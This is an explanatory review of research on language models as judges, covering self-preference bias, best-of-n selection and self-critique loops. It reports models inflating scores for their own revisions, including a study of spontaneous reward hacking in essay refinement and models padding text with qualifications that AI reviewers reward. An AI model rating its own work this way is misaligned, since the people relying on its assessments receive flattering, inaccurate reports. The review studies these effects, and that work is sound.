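Only GPT-4 did better than a judge that approved everything. PaLM-2 seemed to be a strong judge because most of the answers it marked were correct, while GPT-4 was a better judge than its lower percentage suggests. GPT-4 still failed to approve about 8% of its own correct answers, so it would sometimes discard a good answer in best-of-n.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found no such drop from answering to marking. They tested 11 models on 21 tasks, and the models that answered better also tended to mark better. But they measured marking with an F1 score, which can be high even for a judge that approves too many answers. Their judges did so in the creative-writing task, where the share of answers they marked correct was 23 to 36 percentage points higher than the share that were actually correct.

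The models may not have written anything in the writing task. The task came from a collection of human preferences between responses, and the researchers checked each "answer" against a key, so the models seem to have predicted which response people preferred and then marked other models' predictions. If so, the study compared two kinds of judging and doesn't show whether a model writes better than it judges.

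Lin and colleagues also tested whether a model judges answers better on questions it can answer itself. After they controlled for whether the answer being judged was correct, the correlation was weak, below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and always below 0.5. It rose by about 0.35 on average when they gave the judge its own answer for comparison. This comparison can help when a question has one right answer and the model usually finds it. A story has no single right version, so a judge that compared other stories with its own might reward only the ones that resembled it.

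On factual questions, more recent models often judge answers better than they produce them. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but when given a score to judge, it accepted a right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. They calculate that if two people disagreed about a score and one of them was right, the model would accept only the right score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

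Even here, how well the models rejected wrong answers depended on the kind of wrong answer. When Davidson and colleagues asked models whether a song had held a certain place in the American music charts in a given week, the models were better at rejecting a random hit than a song that had held that place a week earlier. They did not test best-of-n, where a model's wrong answers may be more like the previous week's song than the random hit. These results don't establish that a newer model would choose better among its own answers than the models of 2024 did, though it might well.

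### Choosing among one's own creative work

On tasks that depend on taste, the closest test with human readers is small and old. In *Creative Beam Search*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024) had Llama 2 7B write four varied drafts for a creative request and choose the most creative. To reduce the effect of position, they asked it to choose four times, with the drafts in a different order each time, and kept the draft with the most votes. Thirty-one computer science graduate students entered their own requests, then compared the chosen draft with an ordinary response from the same model without knowing which was which.

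Over 217 comparisons, the students preferred the chosen draft 45% of the time and the ordinary response 29% of the time. In the other 26%, they found the two too similar to choose. The four drafts came from a different sampling method, designed to make them varied, so the students may have preferred the chosen draft because of that method rather than because the model chose well.

The sampling method also ranked the four drafts, and the model sometimes chose the top-ranked one. When it did, the students liked that draft and the ordinary response equally often. When the model chose a different draft, they preferred its choice in 34% of all comparisons and the ordinary response in 18%. This suggests that the model's judgment added something, but the difference between the two situations could be due to chance. The students also never saw the rejected drafts, so nobody knows whether a random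 draft would have done as well.

Motwani and colleagues had models choose among their own short stories, and reported that the benefit grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. The bell-curve formula predicts growth with the number of stories whenever a judge is better than chance. But another model rated the stories' quality, so the growth may reflect a taste that the two models share but readers don't.

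*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) came close to testing whether a model can pick the best of its own stories. Models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and then compared pairs of stories written for the same prompt. But the study was about a preference for predictable writing, and each judge saw only stories by another family of models.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) is the best template for testing whether a model can pick the best of its own research ideas. In that study, 79 researchers reviewed 49 ideas from each of three groups: expert ideas, AI ideas, and AI ideas that a human expert had reranked. The reviewers didn't know the source of each idea, and the organisers standardised the style and format to hide it. The new test would have the model that wrote the ideas rerank them instead of the human expert, and the reviewers would also have to rate the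 ideas it rejected.

No published study seems to have had one model both write and select candidates on a task that depends on taste, with experts rating every candidate blind. One reason may be that people who use models to generate ideas usually select the best ones themselves. *A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) covers 61 studies, of which 28 included a stage for choosing among several ideas. Only four of those 28 used a language model to choose.

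The missing experiment would be simple. A current model would write four stories for each of 200 prompts and pick its favourite of each four, once by scoring each story alone and once by comparing all the pairs. Three experts would then rate all 800 stories without knowing the model's picks. If their average ratings were as repeatable as those of the writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a recovery of 20%. Four stories by one model may be harder to tell apart than a human text and an AI text, so the experiment might need more prompts or more experts.

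The experts' ratings would be noisy, so the highest-rated of four stories would lead partly by luck. Using the same ratings to pick the best story and to score it would overstate how much a perfect judge could gain and make the model's recovery look too low. Having one group of experts pick the best story and another score it would understate that gain and make the recovery look too high, because the first group would sometimes pick the wrong story. Reporting both figures would give a range for the true recovery.

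Researchers could also have amateurs and professional editors choose from the same sets of stories, to compare the model's judging with people's. They could have a second model write stories for the same prompts and have both models judge both sets. This would show whether a model that chose badly was a poor judge of stories in general or only of its own.

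## Do models favour their own work, and why?

Suppose the baker also asks a second model for names, and the first model judges both lists. If it mostly picks its own names, there are three possible reasons. Its names may be better. It may favour its own names even when customers prefer the other model's, which is self-preference. Or it may favour machine-written text in general, in which case it would also pick the second model's names over a human's. The Llama judge that gave AI stories full marks seems to have had this general bias.

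Self-preference matters most when a judge compares its own work with someone else's. In best-of-n, one model usually writes every candidate, so a judge that adds a point to all its own names still picks the same winner. An equal bonus therefore can't explain why models have trouble choosing among their own outputs. Self-preference could contribute only if the judge favoured some of its own names more than others, such as the most typical ones.

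### Separating bias from merit

A model that writes well should often pick its own work, so counting how often it does so isn't enough to show bias. On tasks with known answers, researchers can check whether each choice was right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* did this with 11 judges, which compared their own answers with those of seven other models. When the strongest judges favoured their own answers, they were usually right. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the times it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

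Stories have no answer key, so researchers use judges that wrote neither text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give it. If the model ranks its answer first and outside judges rank it third on average, the difference is two places, regardless of how good the answer is.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, made a similar comparison with win rates:

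self-preference = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate outside judges give them

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time. A panel of three outside models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen favoured its own answers slightly less than the panel did. Since both models' answers were machine-written, any general preference for machine-written text should mostly cancel out.

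The method depends on the panel's accuracy. On 100 requests, the panel's verdicts matched those of human annotators 74% of the time. Given how often the panel and the annotators each favoured the stronger model, that is a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.43, close to the 0.41 among the expert writers who judged quality for Chakrabarty and colleagues. The panel's verdicts are usable for averages, but noisy for any single pair.

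### Hard questions and coin tosses

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) found a problem with tests for self-preference that neither known answers nor outside judges solve. Researchers look at cases where the judge's own answer was worse, because a vote for that answer is undeserved. But the judge tends to find these questions hard, and a judge that can't answer a question may not be able to mark other answers to it either. If it guesses, it votes for its own worse answer half the time and looks badly biased.

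The size of this effect depends on how well the judge writes. Let A be the share of questions on which its own answer is better. Then:

measured bias = (1 − A) × (votes for its own answer when worse) − A × (votes against its own answer when better)

Suppose a judge's own answers should win 10% of the time, but it picks each winner at random, with a 50% chance of choosing its own. Its measured bias is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 40 percentage points, even though it doesn't favour its own work. Chen and colleagues measured a bias of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and only 2.1 points for the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

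To correct for guessing, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question, and had the judge compare it with the same rival:

excess = chance of a vote for its own worse answer − chance of a vote for the substitute

The question is just as hard in both comparisons, but in the second the judge has no answer of its own to favour. If several other models also gave worse answers, the researchers averaged the judge's votes for them. They then tested whether the average excess was above zero.

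They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and 9 datasets. These five results show how much the correction can change:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for substitutes | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Everyday requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Everyday requests | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
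| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The smallest Qwen model in Chen and colleagues' study chose between answers effectively at random, so its large measured bias towards its own answers was probably not real. Gemma 2 9B voted for its own worse answers less often than the Qwen model did, but it showed a real bias towards its own work.

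Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference stayed statistically significant after the correction. An example seems to mean one judge on one dataset, since 28 of the 54 such combinations in the results pass the test. Roytburg and colleagues also report that evaluator uncertainty explains an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, but that average includes reductions of more than 100% from judges that preferred other models' worse answers to their own. In the 28 significant combinations, the correction removed about 75% of the original figure and left an average excess of roughly 10 percentage points. Self-preference is therefore rarer and smaller than it first appeared, but some judges do have it.

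Mistakes that the judge shares with other models probably don't explain all of the remaining excess. A model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia will choose "Sydney" whoever wrote it, and a substitute answer of "Melbourne" wouldn't reveal this. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were similar, though less precise.

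### From right answers to taste

This correction is harder to apply to tasks that depend on taste because two losing answers can differ greatly in quality, whereas two wrong answers to a sum are equally wrong. Suppose customers rate three names for a bakery, giving the rival name 7 out of 10, the judge's own name 6.5 and the substitute 3. A fair judge that sometimes makes mistakes will vote for its own name more often than for the substitute, and the test will count the difference as self-preference. If the ratings of the two losing names were reversed, the test could miss a real bias.

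Such differences may average out over many questions. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges and their substitutes had similar win rates overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but they may still be poorly matched in some tests. For news summaries, GPT-4's substitutes were newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4 may have voted for their summaries because they were better, so its negative excess isn't strong evidence of a bias against its own work.

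The correction removed about 99% of measured self-preference on mathematics and 89% on programming, but only 83% on translation, 79% on everyday requests and 68% on truthfulness. Models may favour themselves more when there is no single right answer. However, on those last three tasks, a panel of other language models decided which answers were worse, so the larger remaining self-preference could also come from poor matching or from a difference in taste between the judge and the panel.

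*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* argues that its findings should carry over to subjective tasks, because the same training produces the bias there too and because many subjective tasks contain facts that can be checked. A persuasive essay does contain such facts, but a bakery name hardly does. The argument about training may be right, but it assumes that the bias has the same cause in subjective tasks.

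In matters of taste, a model's bias towards its own work is also hard to distinguish from a preference for a certain style. A person who likes short names will tend to write them, and will like them whoever wrote them. A model may do the same. If customers prefer longer names, the model will rate its own short names higher than the reference standard supports, which counts as self-preference under the usual definition. But it would overrate anyone else's short names just as much. A test for self-preference in matters of taste would therefore need human ratings of every text, and substitutes that match the judge's own text in style as well as quality.

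### Are stronger models fairer?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove differences in quality from the start. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each answer out of 10. Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. On a deliberately difficult sample, these classifications matched those of three human experts 79.8% of the time.

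Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models. It saw every pair in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted a vote only if the model chose the same answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the model chose a given answer in both orders when comparing two other models' work.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, firmly chose its own answers in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

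A stronger model isn't necessarily a fairer judge. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reported that making a model smarter may make it a more biased judge, and Yang and colleagues say that stronger capabilities often go with larger bias. But their results for individual models don't show a simple trend. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured itself by 22.6 points, while an older version favoured itself by only 2.4. The larger of two Gemma 3 models favoured itself slightly less than the smaller one, and Llama 3.3 70B favoured other models' answers more strongly than Llama 3.1 8B did.

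The baseline that Yang and colleagues define can't remove general preferences for style, though they say it also does this. It counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge sticks to its choice. This corrects for indecision, but a judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers will still seem to favour itself.

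Other studies appear to disagree about the effect of model size because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues found less bias in larger models, but guessing inflates their figures for the smallest ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more likely to favour their own answers when they were wrong. Roytburg and colleagues found that this tendency persisted after their correction. A stronger model can therefore make fewer unfair choices overall and still be less likely to reject its own mistakes.

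### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They found that the better a model was at recognising its own news summaries, the more strongly it favoured them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, objected that the study did not compare the judges with human evaluators. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the summaries the models favoured were simply better. Roytburg and colleagues' rerun, where the excess turned negative on news summaries, used the summaries from Panickssery and colleagues' study.

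A more direct test is to make recognition harder. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng report that leading models can tell their own outputs from others' without labels. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, as one would expect if recognition were the cause. But paraphrasing away all the stylistic cues could bring self-preference back, so recognition of style can't be the whole explanation. A judge may also favour its own answer because it agrees with what the answer says.

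Roytburg and colleagues offer another argument against recognition. They found that each judge was about as uncertain when judging its own worse answers as when judging substitutes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their measure ignores which way the judge leans. A judge that gives its own answer a 70% chance and the substitute a 30% chance is equally uncertain in both cases, even though it clearly favours its own answer.

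### Predictable text

Wataoka and colleagues found significant self-preference in GPT-4 and suggested a cause that doesn't require the model to know what it wrote. A judge may simply prefer text that it finds predictable. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average log probability of each piece of text)

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives every piece of the text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely options each time. A model tends to write text that it gives a high probability, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it.

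If this explanation is right, a judge should also favour text by other models that write in a similar way, and text by humans who write predictably. The same mechanism could produce both self-preference and a general preference for machine-written text. Tutone and colleagues found that their judge gave less predictable stories lower marks for originality, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that predictability was the cause.

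Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, looked for self-preference in a task that involved no writing. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 sentences as ingredients for a story from the same list of 200, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each model did this 30 times, then all ten rated every selection from 1 to 7 on criteria such as originality and coherence.

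Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how generous each judge was. After they also excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same few scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points, which is practically zero. It was 0.18 with those two judges included.

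Chae and colleagues count this against the predictability explanation. A simple program could identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the models had recognisable habits. Each judge's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it. But every selection used sentences from the same list, so the wording was equally predictable whichever model had chosen it. The experiment shows that familiar selections aren't enough to produce self-preference on average, but it hardly tests a preference for predictable prose.

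Individual judges also differ from the average. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary by judge, it typically varied by about half a point. Some models favoured themselves and others did the opposite, as in Yang and colleagues' study, so any explanation that predicts self-preference in every judge must be incomplete.

### Shared style and training

If judges respond to style, making two models write alike should reduce the bias. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. With an "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's measured bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The bias that remained may have come from content. But rewriting could have made the answers more similar in quality, which by itself would lower the measured bias of a judge that often guesses.

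They also trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same collection of conversations, after which the models' measured biases were only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The paper gives two sets of figures for the bias before this training, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result is consistent with shared training data giving models a shared taste, but the new training could also have made them better judges.

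A related concern is preference leakage. Developers often train new models on text written by older ones, and Tech Times describes how a judge may then favour a model that learned from the judge's own output or a related model's. This bias could look like impartial approval because the judge and the writer have different names. It wasn't important in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, where excluding substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results.

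Style and predictability are also hard to separate. Rewriting a text changes how predictable it is, and a model's writing is probably more predictable to another model trained on the same data. The experiments show that the wording of a text affects self-preference, but not which property of the wording matters.

### When the judge is told who wrote it

All these causes concern what a judge can detect in the text. Authorship labels have a separate effect, which can work in the opposite direction. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions in 30 of these styles. Then 556 people and 13 models chose whether Queneau's passage, in English translation, or GPT-4's better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some true labels and some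 swapped labels.

A second experiment used 14 models as both writers and judges. The table shows how often judges chose the AI passage:

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, second experiment | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

In the first experiment, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7 (the differences between the last two columns). Compared with no labels, true labels made the models choose the AI passages 19.6 points less often and people 7.5 points less often. Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the bias, because the models showed a similar one when the labels were only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when the AI was labelled an "award-winning AI".

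The label sometimes led the models to choose a version with an obvious fault. One of the styles forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. The models chose this version 29% of the time under an AI label and 64% under a human one. People showed the opposite pattern, choosing it 39% of the time under an AI label and 18% under a human one, though each of these figures is based on fewer than 40 judgments.

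A judge can like AI text when it doesn't know the source but mark it down when it does, because the text and the label affect its verdict separately. In the second experiment, the models slightly preferred the AI passages without labels, with odds of about 1.2 to 1. Correct labels cut the odds to about 0.66 to 1, and swapped labels raised them to about 1.9 to 1. The passages were equally appealing in all three cases, but the label added a penalty or a bonus. A large enough penalty could cancel even a strong preference for AI text, like the Llama judge's.

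Labels can also create self-preference where there was none. Chae and colleagues took selections that a judge had rated about equally and told it that each was either "your own selection" or from "another language model". Selections with the first label scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of their true source, and all ten judges leaned this way. This is compatible with Haverals and Martin's findings because they compared AI with human authorship, whereas Chae and colleagues compared the judge with other models.

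Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals. The judges again gave proposals with the "own" label higher scores overall and for novelty and excitement. But they gave them slightly lower scores for feasibility, which a simple bonus for their own work wouldn't explain.

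## Does it help when a model criticises and revises its own work?

Self-critique might help a baker who dislikes all ten suggested names, whereas choosing among them can't. In its full form, the model writes a draft, criticises it, revises it to address the criticism, and keeps whichever version it rates higher. It can then repeat the process from that version.

Judgement enters this loop at three points. Suppose the draft is "Feuilletage". The model has to notice that customers can't spell it over the telephone, think of a repair such as "The Flaky Layer", and decide whether the new name is better overall. It may worry about spelling when customers really mind that the name sounds expensive. It may find the right fault but write a duller name, or keep the duller name because the fault is gone. (Some loops skip the last decision and always keep the newest version.)

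That last decision is also where self-preference could do the most harm. If a person wrote the draft, only the revision gets the model's bonus for its own work. If the model wrote both versions, an equal bonus for each cancels out, as it does in best-of-n.

### Scores that rise without the quality

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, first measured how a model's bias towards its own work changes over rounds of revision. They ran the loop for ten rounds with models including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. The tasks were translating into English from four languages, writing a text that included about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. They defined bias as:

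bias = average of (model's score for its own output − true score)

A perfect translation scores 0. Each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. Ideally, people would set the true score, but having them rate every text would have been too expensive, so Xu and colleagues used an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation, rescaled to match the spread of human ratings.

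Bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks. As a check on the automatic measure, a graduate student marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before the first revision and after the tenth:

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

At first, GPT-4 overlooked the equivalent of about one and a half major errors per text. By the end, it overlooked the equivalent of almost three, and the translations had not measurably improved.

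GPT-4 mistranslated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do, writing instead about healthy rats that had developed it. Two revisions later, it had changed "he added" to "he elaborated" but had not fixed the error. GPT-4 raised its own score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score stayed at −11.

Some of this growth would occur even if the model had no preference for its own work. The loop keeps a revision only when the model scores it higher, so the score never falls. Suppose ten revisions leave the quality unchanged, and the model's scores are right on average but vary randomly. The highest of the eleven scores would lie about 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, and the formula would count all of that as bias. In a separate test without revision, LLaMA-2 7B's bias rose from 8.75 to 20.9 when it scored 32 translations of each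 text instead of one.

Luck can't explain the bias before the first revision, though, or the results of another experiment. Xu and colleagues had three models paraphrase translations by a different system, with no step for rejecting a bad paraphrase. The paraphrases were mostly worse than the originals, but the models judged them to be improvements. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a related effect outside writing, with models becoming more overconfident in their answers over five rounds of self-improvement.

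### Essays and stories

Translation has a reference text, so it is only partly a matter of taste. The closest test on writing is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), which used 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. Over five rounds, one copy of a model criticised and scored each essay, and another copy rewrote it. Three human annotators then scored each version on the same rubric, without seeing the earlier ones.

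With GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. This loop always kept the newest version, so the rise can't be explained by the judge keeping only the versions it liked. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores levelled off after one round or fell later. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but by less, and the annotators' scores rose towards the end.

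A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the annotators', so the inflation came from taking part in the loop, not just from using a model as the judge. The inflation was clear when the judge and the writer saw the same number of past rounds, and statistically insignificant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues think that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. But each condition had only 23 essays, so the inflation could be real even where it was statistically insignificant.

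*Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first critique of a story brought the largest gain and later ones added much less. Annotators' scores for essays followed a similar pattern, but here models did the scoring. Some stories scored 100% after two or three rounds, so further rounds could not raise their scores.

### Revising for a reviewer

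Current models can write fluent revisions that contain few errors, so what they change matters more. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. In one condition, a model reviewed each paragraph as a peer reviewer would, listed its main weaknesses and revised it, three times over. In the other, it only polished the language. The table shows how many qualifications without support in the original paragraph each version contained per 100 words:

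| Model | Polish only, round 3 | Self-review, round 1 | Self-review, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.03 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

GPT-6 Astra retracted a quarter of the authors' claims after one round of self-review, compared with 0.2% after one round of polishing. Some added caution was expected, because the prompt told the model to address the review, and a model that has to list weaknesses will list some even if the paragraph has none worth mentioning.

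Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims, but that a careful reader would learn nothing new from most of the added qualifications. AI reviewers gave higher scores to rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns, and those scores fell when the researchers removed only the qualifications. In a small study, human readers found the same rewrites harder to read, so a model revising for an AI reviewer would be rewarded for text that people like less.

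These results also limit the finding that bias grows with every round. For the two GPT models, almost all of the change came in the first round. Only Claude Opus 5.5 kept adding qualifications, and it added far fewer than the GPT models did.

### Rating one's own rewrites

A small informal test on a personal website had models rate sentences from reviews in a literary magazine on a scale of 1 to 100, rewrite them and rate the rewrites. A model scored well if it rated its rewrites higher than the originals. The first version set no limit on changes, and the highest scorer, Claude Sonnet 4, embellished freely. The second version required models to change exactly three words.

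GPT-5 came last in the second version by a wide margin. It rated "All of the names hold deeper meanings" at 76 and its own edit, "All the names whisper deeper meaning", at 72. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rated the same original sentence at 55 and its own edit, "Every name cradles hidden meanings", at 75, although the test's author hated the word "cradles".

GPT-5 may still be as good a reviser despite its low ratings. In a loop that keeps whichever version the model rates higher, a model that recognises that its edit is worse will keep the original sentence, while Sonnet 3.7 would keep "cradles". The author also warns that a model would get a perfect score if it rated its own style highly and everything else badly. The test measures whether a model's edits match its own preferences, and no readers rated the sentences.

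### Diagnosis and repair

These experiments show that models often misjudge whether a revision is better, but they don't show whether models can find the fault to begin with. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the steps separately by having twelve models score web pages, diagnose faults, repair them and create new pages from a written request.

The seven strongest models agreed moderately with professional designers on overall scores, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57. To test diagnosis and repair, the researchers planted faults such as poor spacing or colour in 660 pages. A model saw the original and the damaged page side by side. For a full diagnosis, it had to pick the damaged page, name every kind of fault, and mark every affected region and no others.

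Claude Opus 5 did best, picking the damaged page 91.1% of the time but completing the full diagnosis only 24.7% of the time. The marking was strict, since a critique that names the right fault can still be useful if its box is slightly wrong. But the test was easier than self-critique, because a model criticising its own page has no faultless copy to compare it with.

Claude Opus 5 nevertheless repaired 75.6% of the pages, about three times as many as it fully diagnosed. One reason is that the models also received the page's code, where a fault can be easier to find than in the picture. When Deng and colleagues removed the picture, Kimi K3's success rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, though Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

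Judging a page and fixing it are partly separate abilities. A model can correctly identify a spacing fault but break something else when it changes the code, or it can repair a page after naming the wrong kind of fault. Among the seven strongest models, the correlation between judging a page correctly and repairing it successfully was between 0.07 and 0.44.

Still, correct diagnoses helped with repairs. On pages where the model had correctly identified the damaged version and the kinds of fault, having its diagnosis raised the repair success rate by 24.2 percentage points for Qwen3.8-Max and 17.2 points for Kimi K3. On pages where Kimi K3's diagnosis was wrong, having it lowered the success rate by 17.5 points compared with having none.

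Overall scores would also make a poor test of whether to accept a repair. After Deng and colleagues planted the faults, two Qwen models gave 83.5% and 86.4% of the pages the same overall score as before. Some of the faults were mild, so a designer's score might not always have changed either. But in a loop that relied on these scores, a damaged page and its repaired version would usually score the same.

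Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, also found that models struggle to identify what needs fixing. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems, including law questions and humanities essays, and marked the answers against checklists of about ten items each. Over five attempts without feedback, no model improved by more than 2.6 percentage points. The share of problems on which Gemini 2.5 Pro met every item rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, compared with 75.8% when it was given the checklist.

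The checklist may have given away part of the solution as well as pointing out faults, because many of its items came from reference answers. No such list exists for a bakery name or a story unless someone writes down what readers want.

### Critics that mention everything

Human critics don't work through a full checklist either. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model critiques of 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback. Each photograph had three critiques by people and three by models. The human critiques averaged 54 words, while the models averaged 101 to 151 when the prompt asked for 50 to 150.

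Four model judges then saw one human and one model critique of the same photograph and chose the one more useful to the photographer. The researchers repeated this with critiques for which the prompt asked for only 30 to 60 words. The table shows how often the judges chose the model's critique, averaged over the four:

| Critic | 50–150 words | 30–60 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.2% | 86.2% |
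| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 74.5% | 57.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 33.5% | 28.7% |

Length therefore accounts for part of the preference. Claude Opus 5 preferred Gemma's critiques 67% of the time without the length limit and 46% with it. Preferring longer critiques isn't necessarily a bias, because they can contain more useful advice. The choice of judge mattered even more for the weaker critics. GPT-4o preferred InternVL3's longer critiques 81% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 preferred them 9% of the time. People rated only how similar the critiques were, so we don't know which ones photographers would have found useful.

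People and models differed more clearly in which topics they discussed. People mentioned composition in 48% of critiques and mood in about 11%. With the longer limit, every model mentioned composition in at least 97% of critiques and mood in at least 61%. The shorter limit lowered these rates, but the models still covered most topics far more often than people did. A reviser that acts on every comment from such a critic will change parts of the work that were fine.

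Training a model to give feedback may help. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) rewarded a model for feedback that was specific to the story and addressed its most critical problem. The trained model did better than leading models, including Gemini, in human and automatic evaluations.

### When revision helps

Revision works best on faults that are easy to recognise. When Xu and colleagues asked for texts containing a list of concepts, GPT-3.5 Turbo included all of them about 2% of the time at first and about 20% by the fifth round. Models also usually accept such corrections. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four smaller models edits that a program had confirmed as fixes, such as adding a required word. The models rejected 15.3%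 of the fixes to their own drafts, while models that had not written those drafts rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and the study didn't test changes of style.

Feedback from outside the model also helps. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the location, type and severity of its translation errors, as identified by a program that had seen the reference translation. GPT-4 then translated the mice correctly, and its human evaluation score rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions. In Lee and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% when the feedback identified the items it had missed. For a bakery name, the equivalent would be customers saying what they dislike.

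But a model given good feedback may still change a draft too much. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, each with a human expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave three models the same drafts and comments to work from. The students made small changes that went in different directions. The models made larger changes that all shifted the essays' meaning the same way, by a numerical measure, even when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections.

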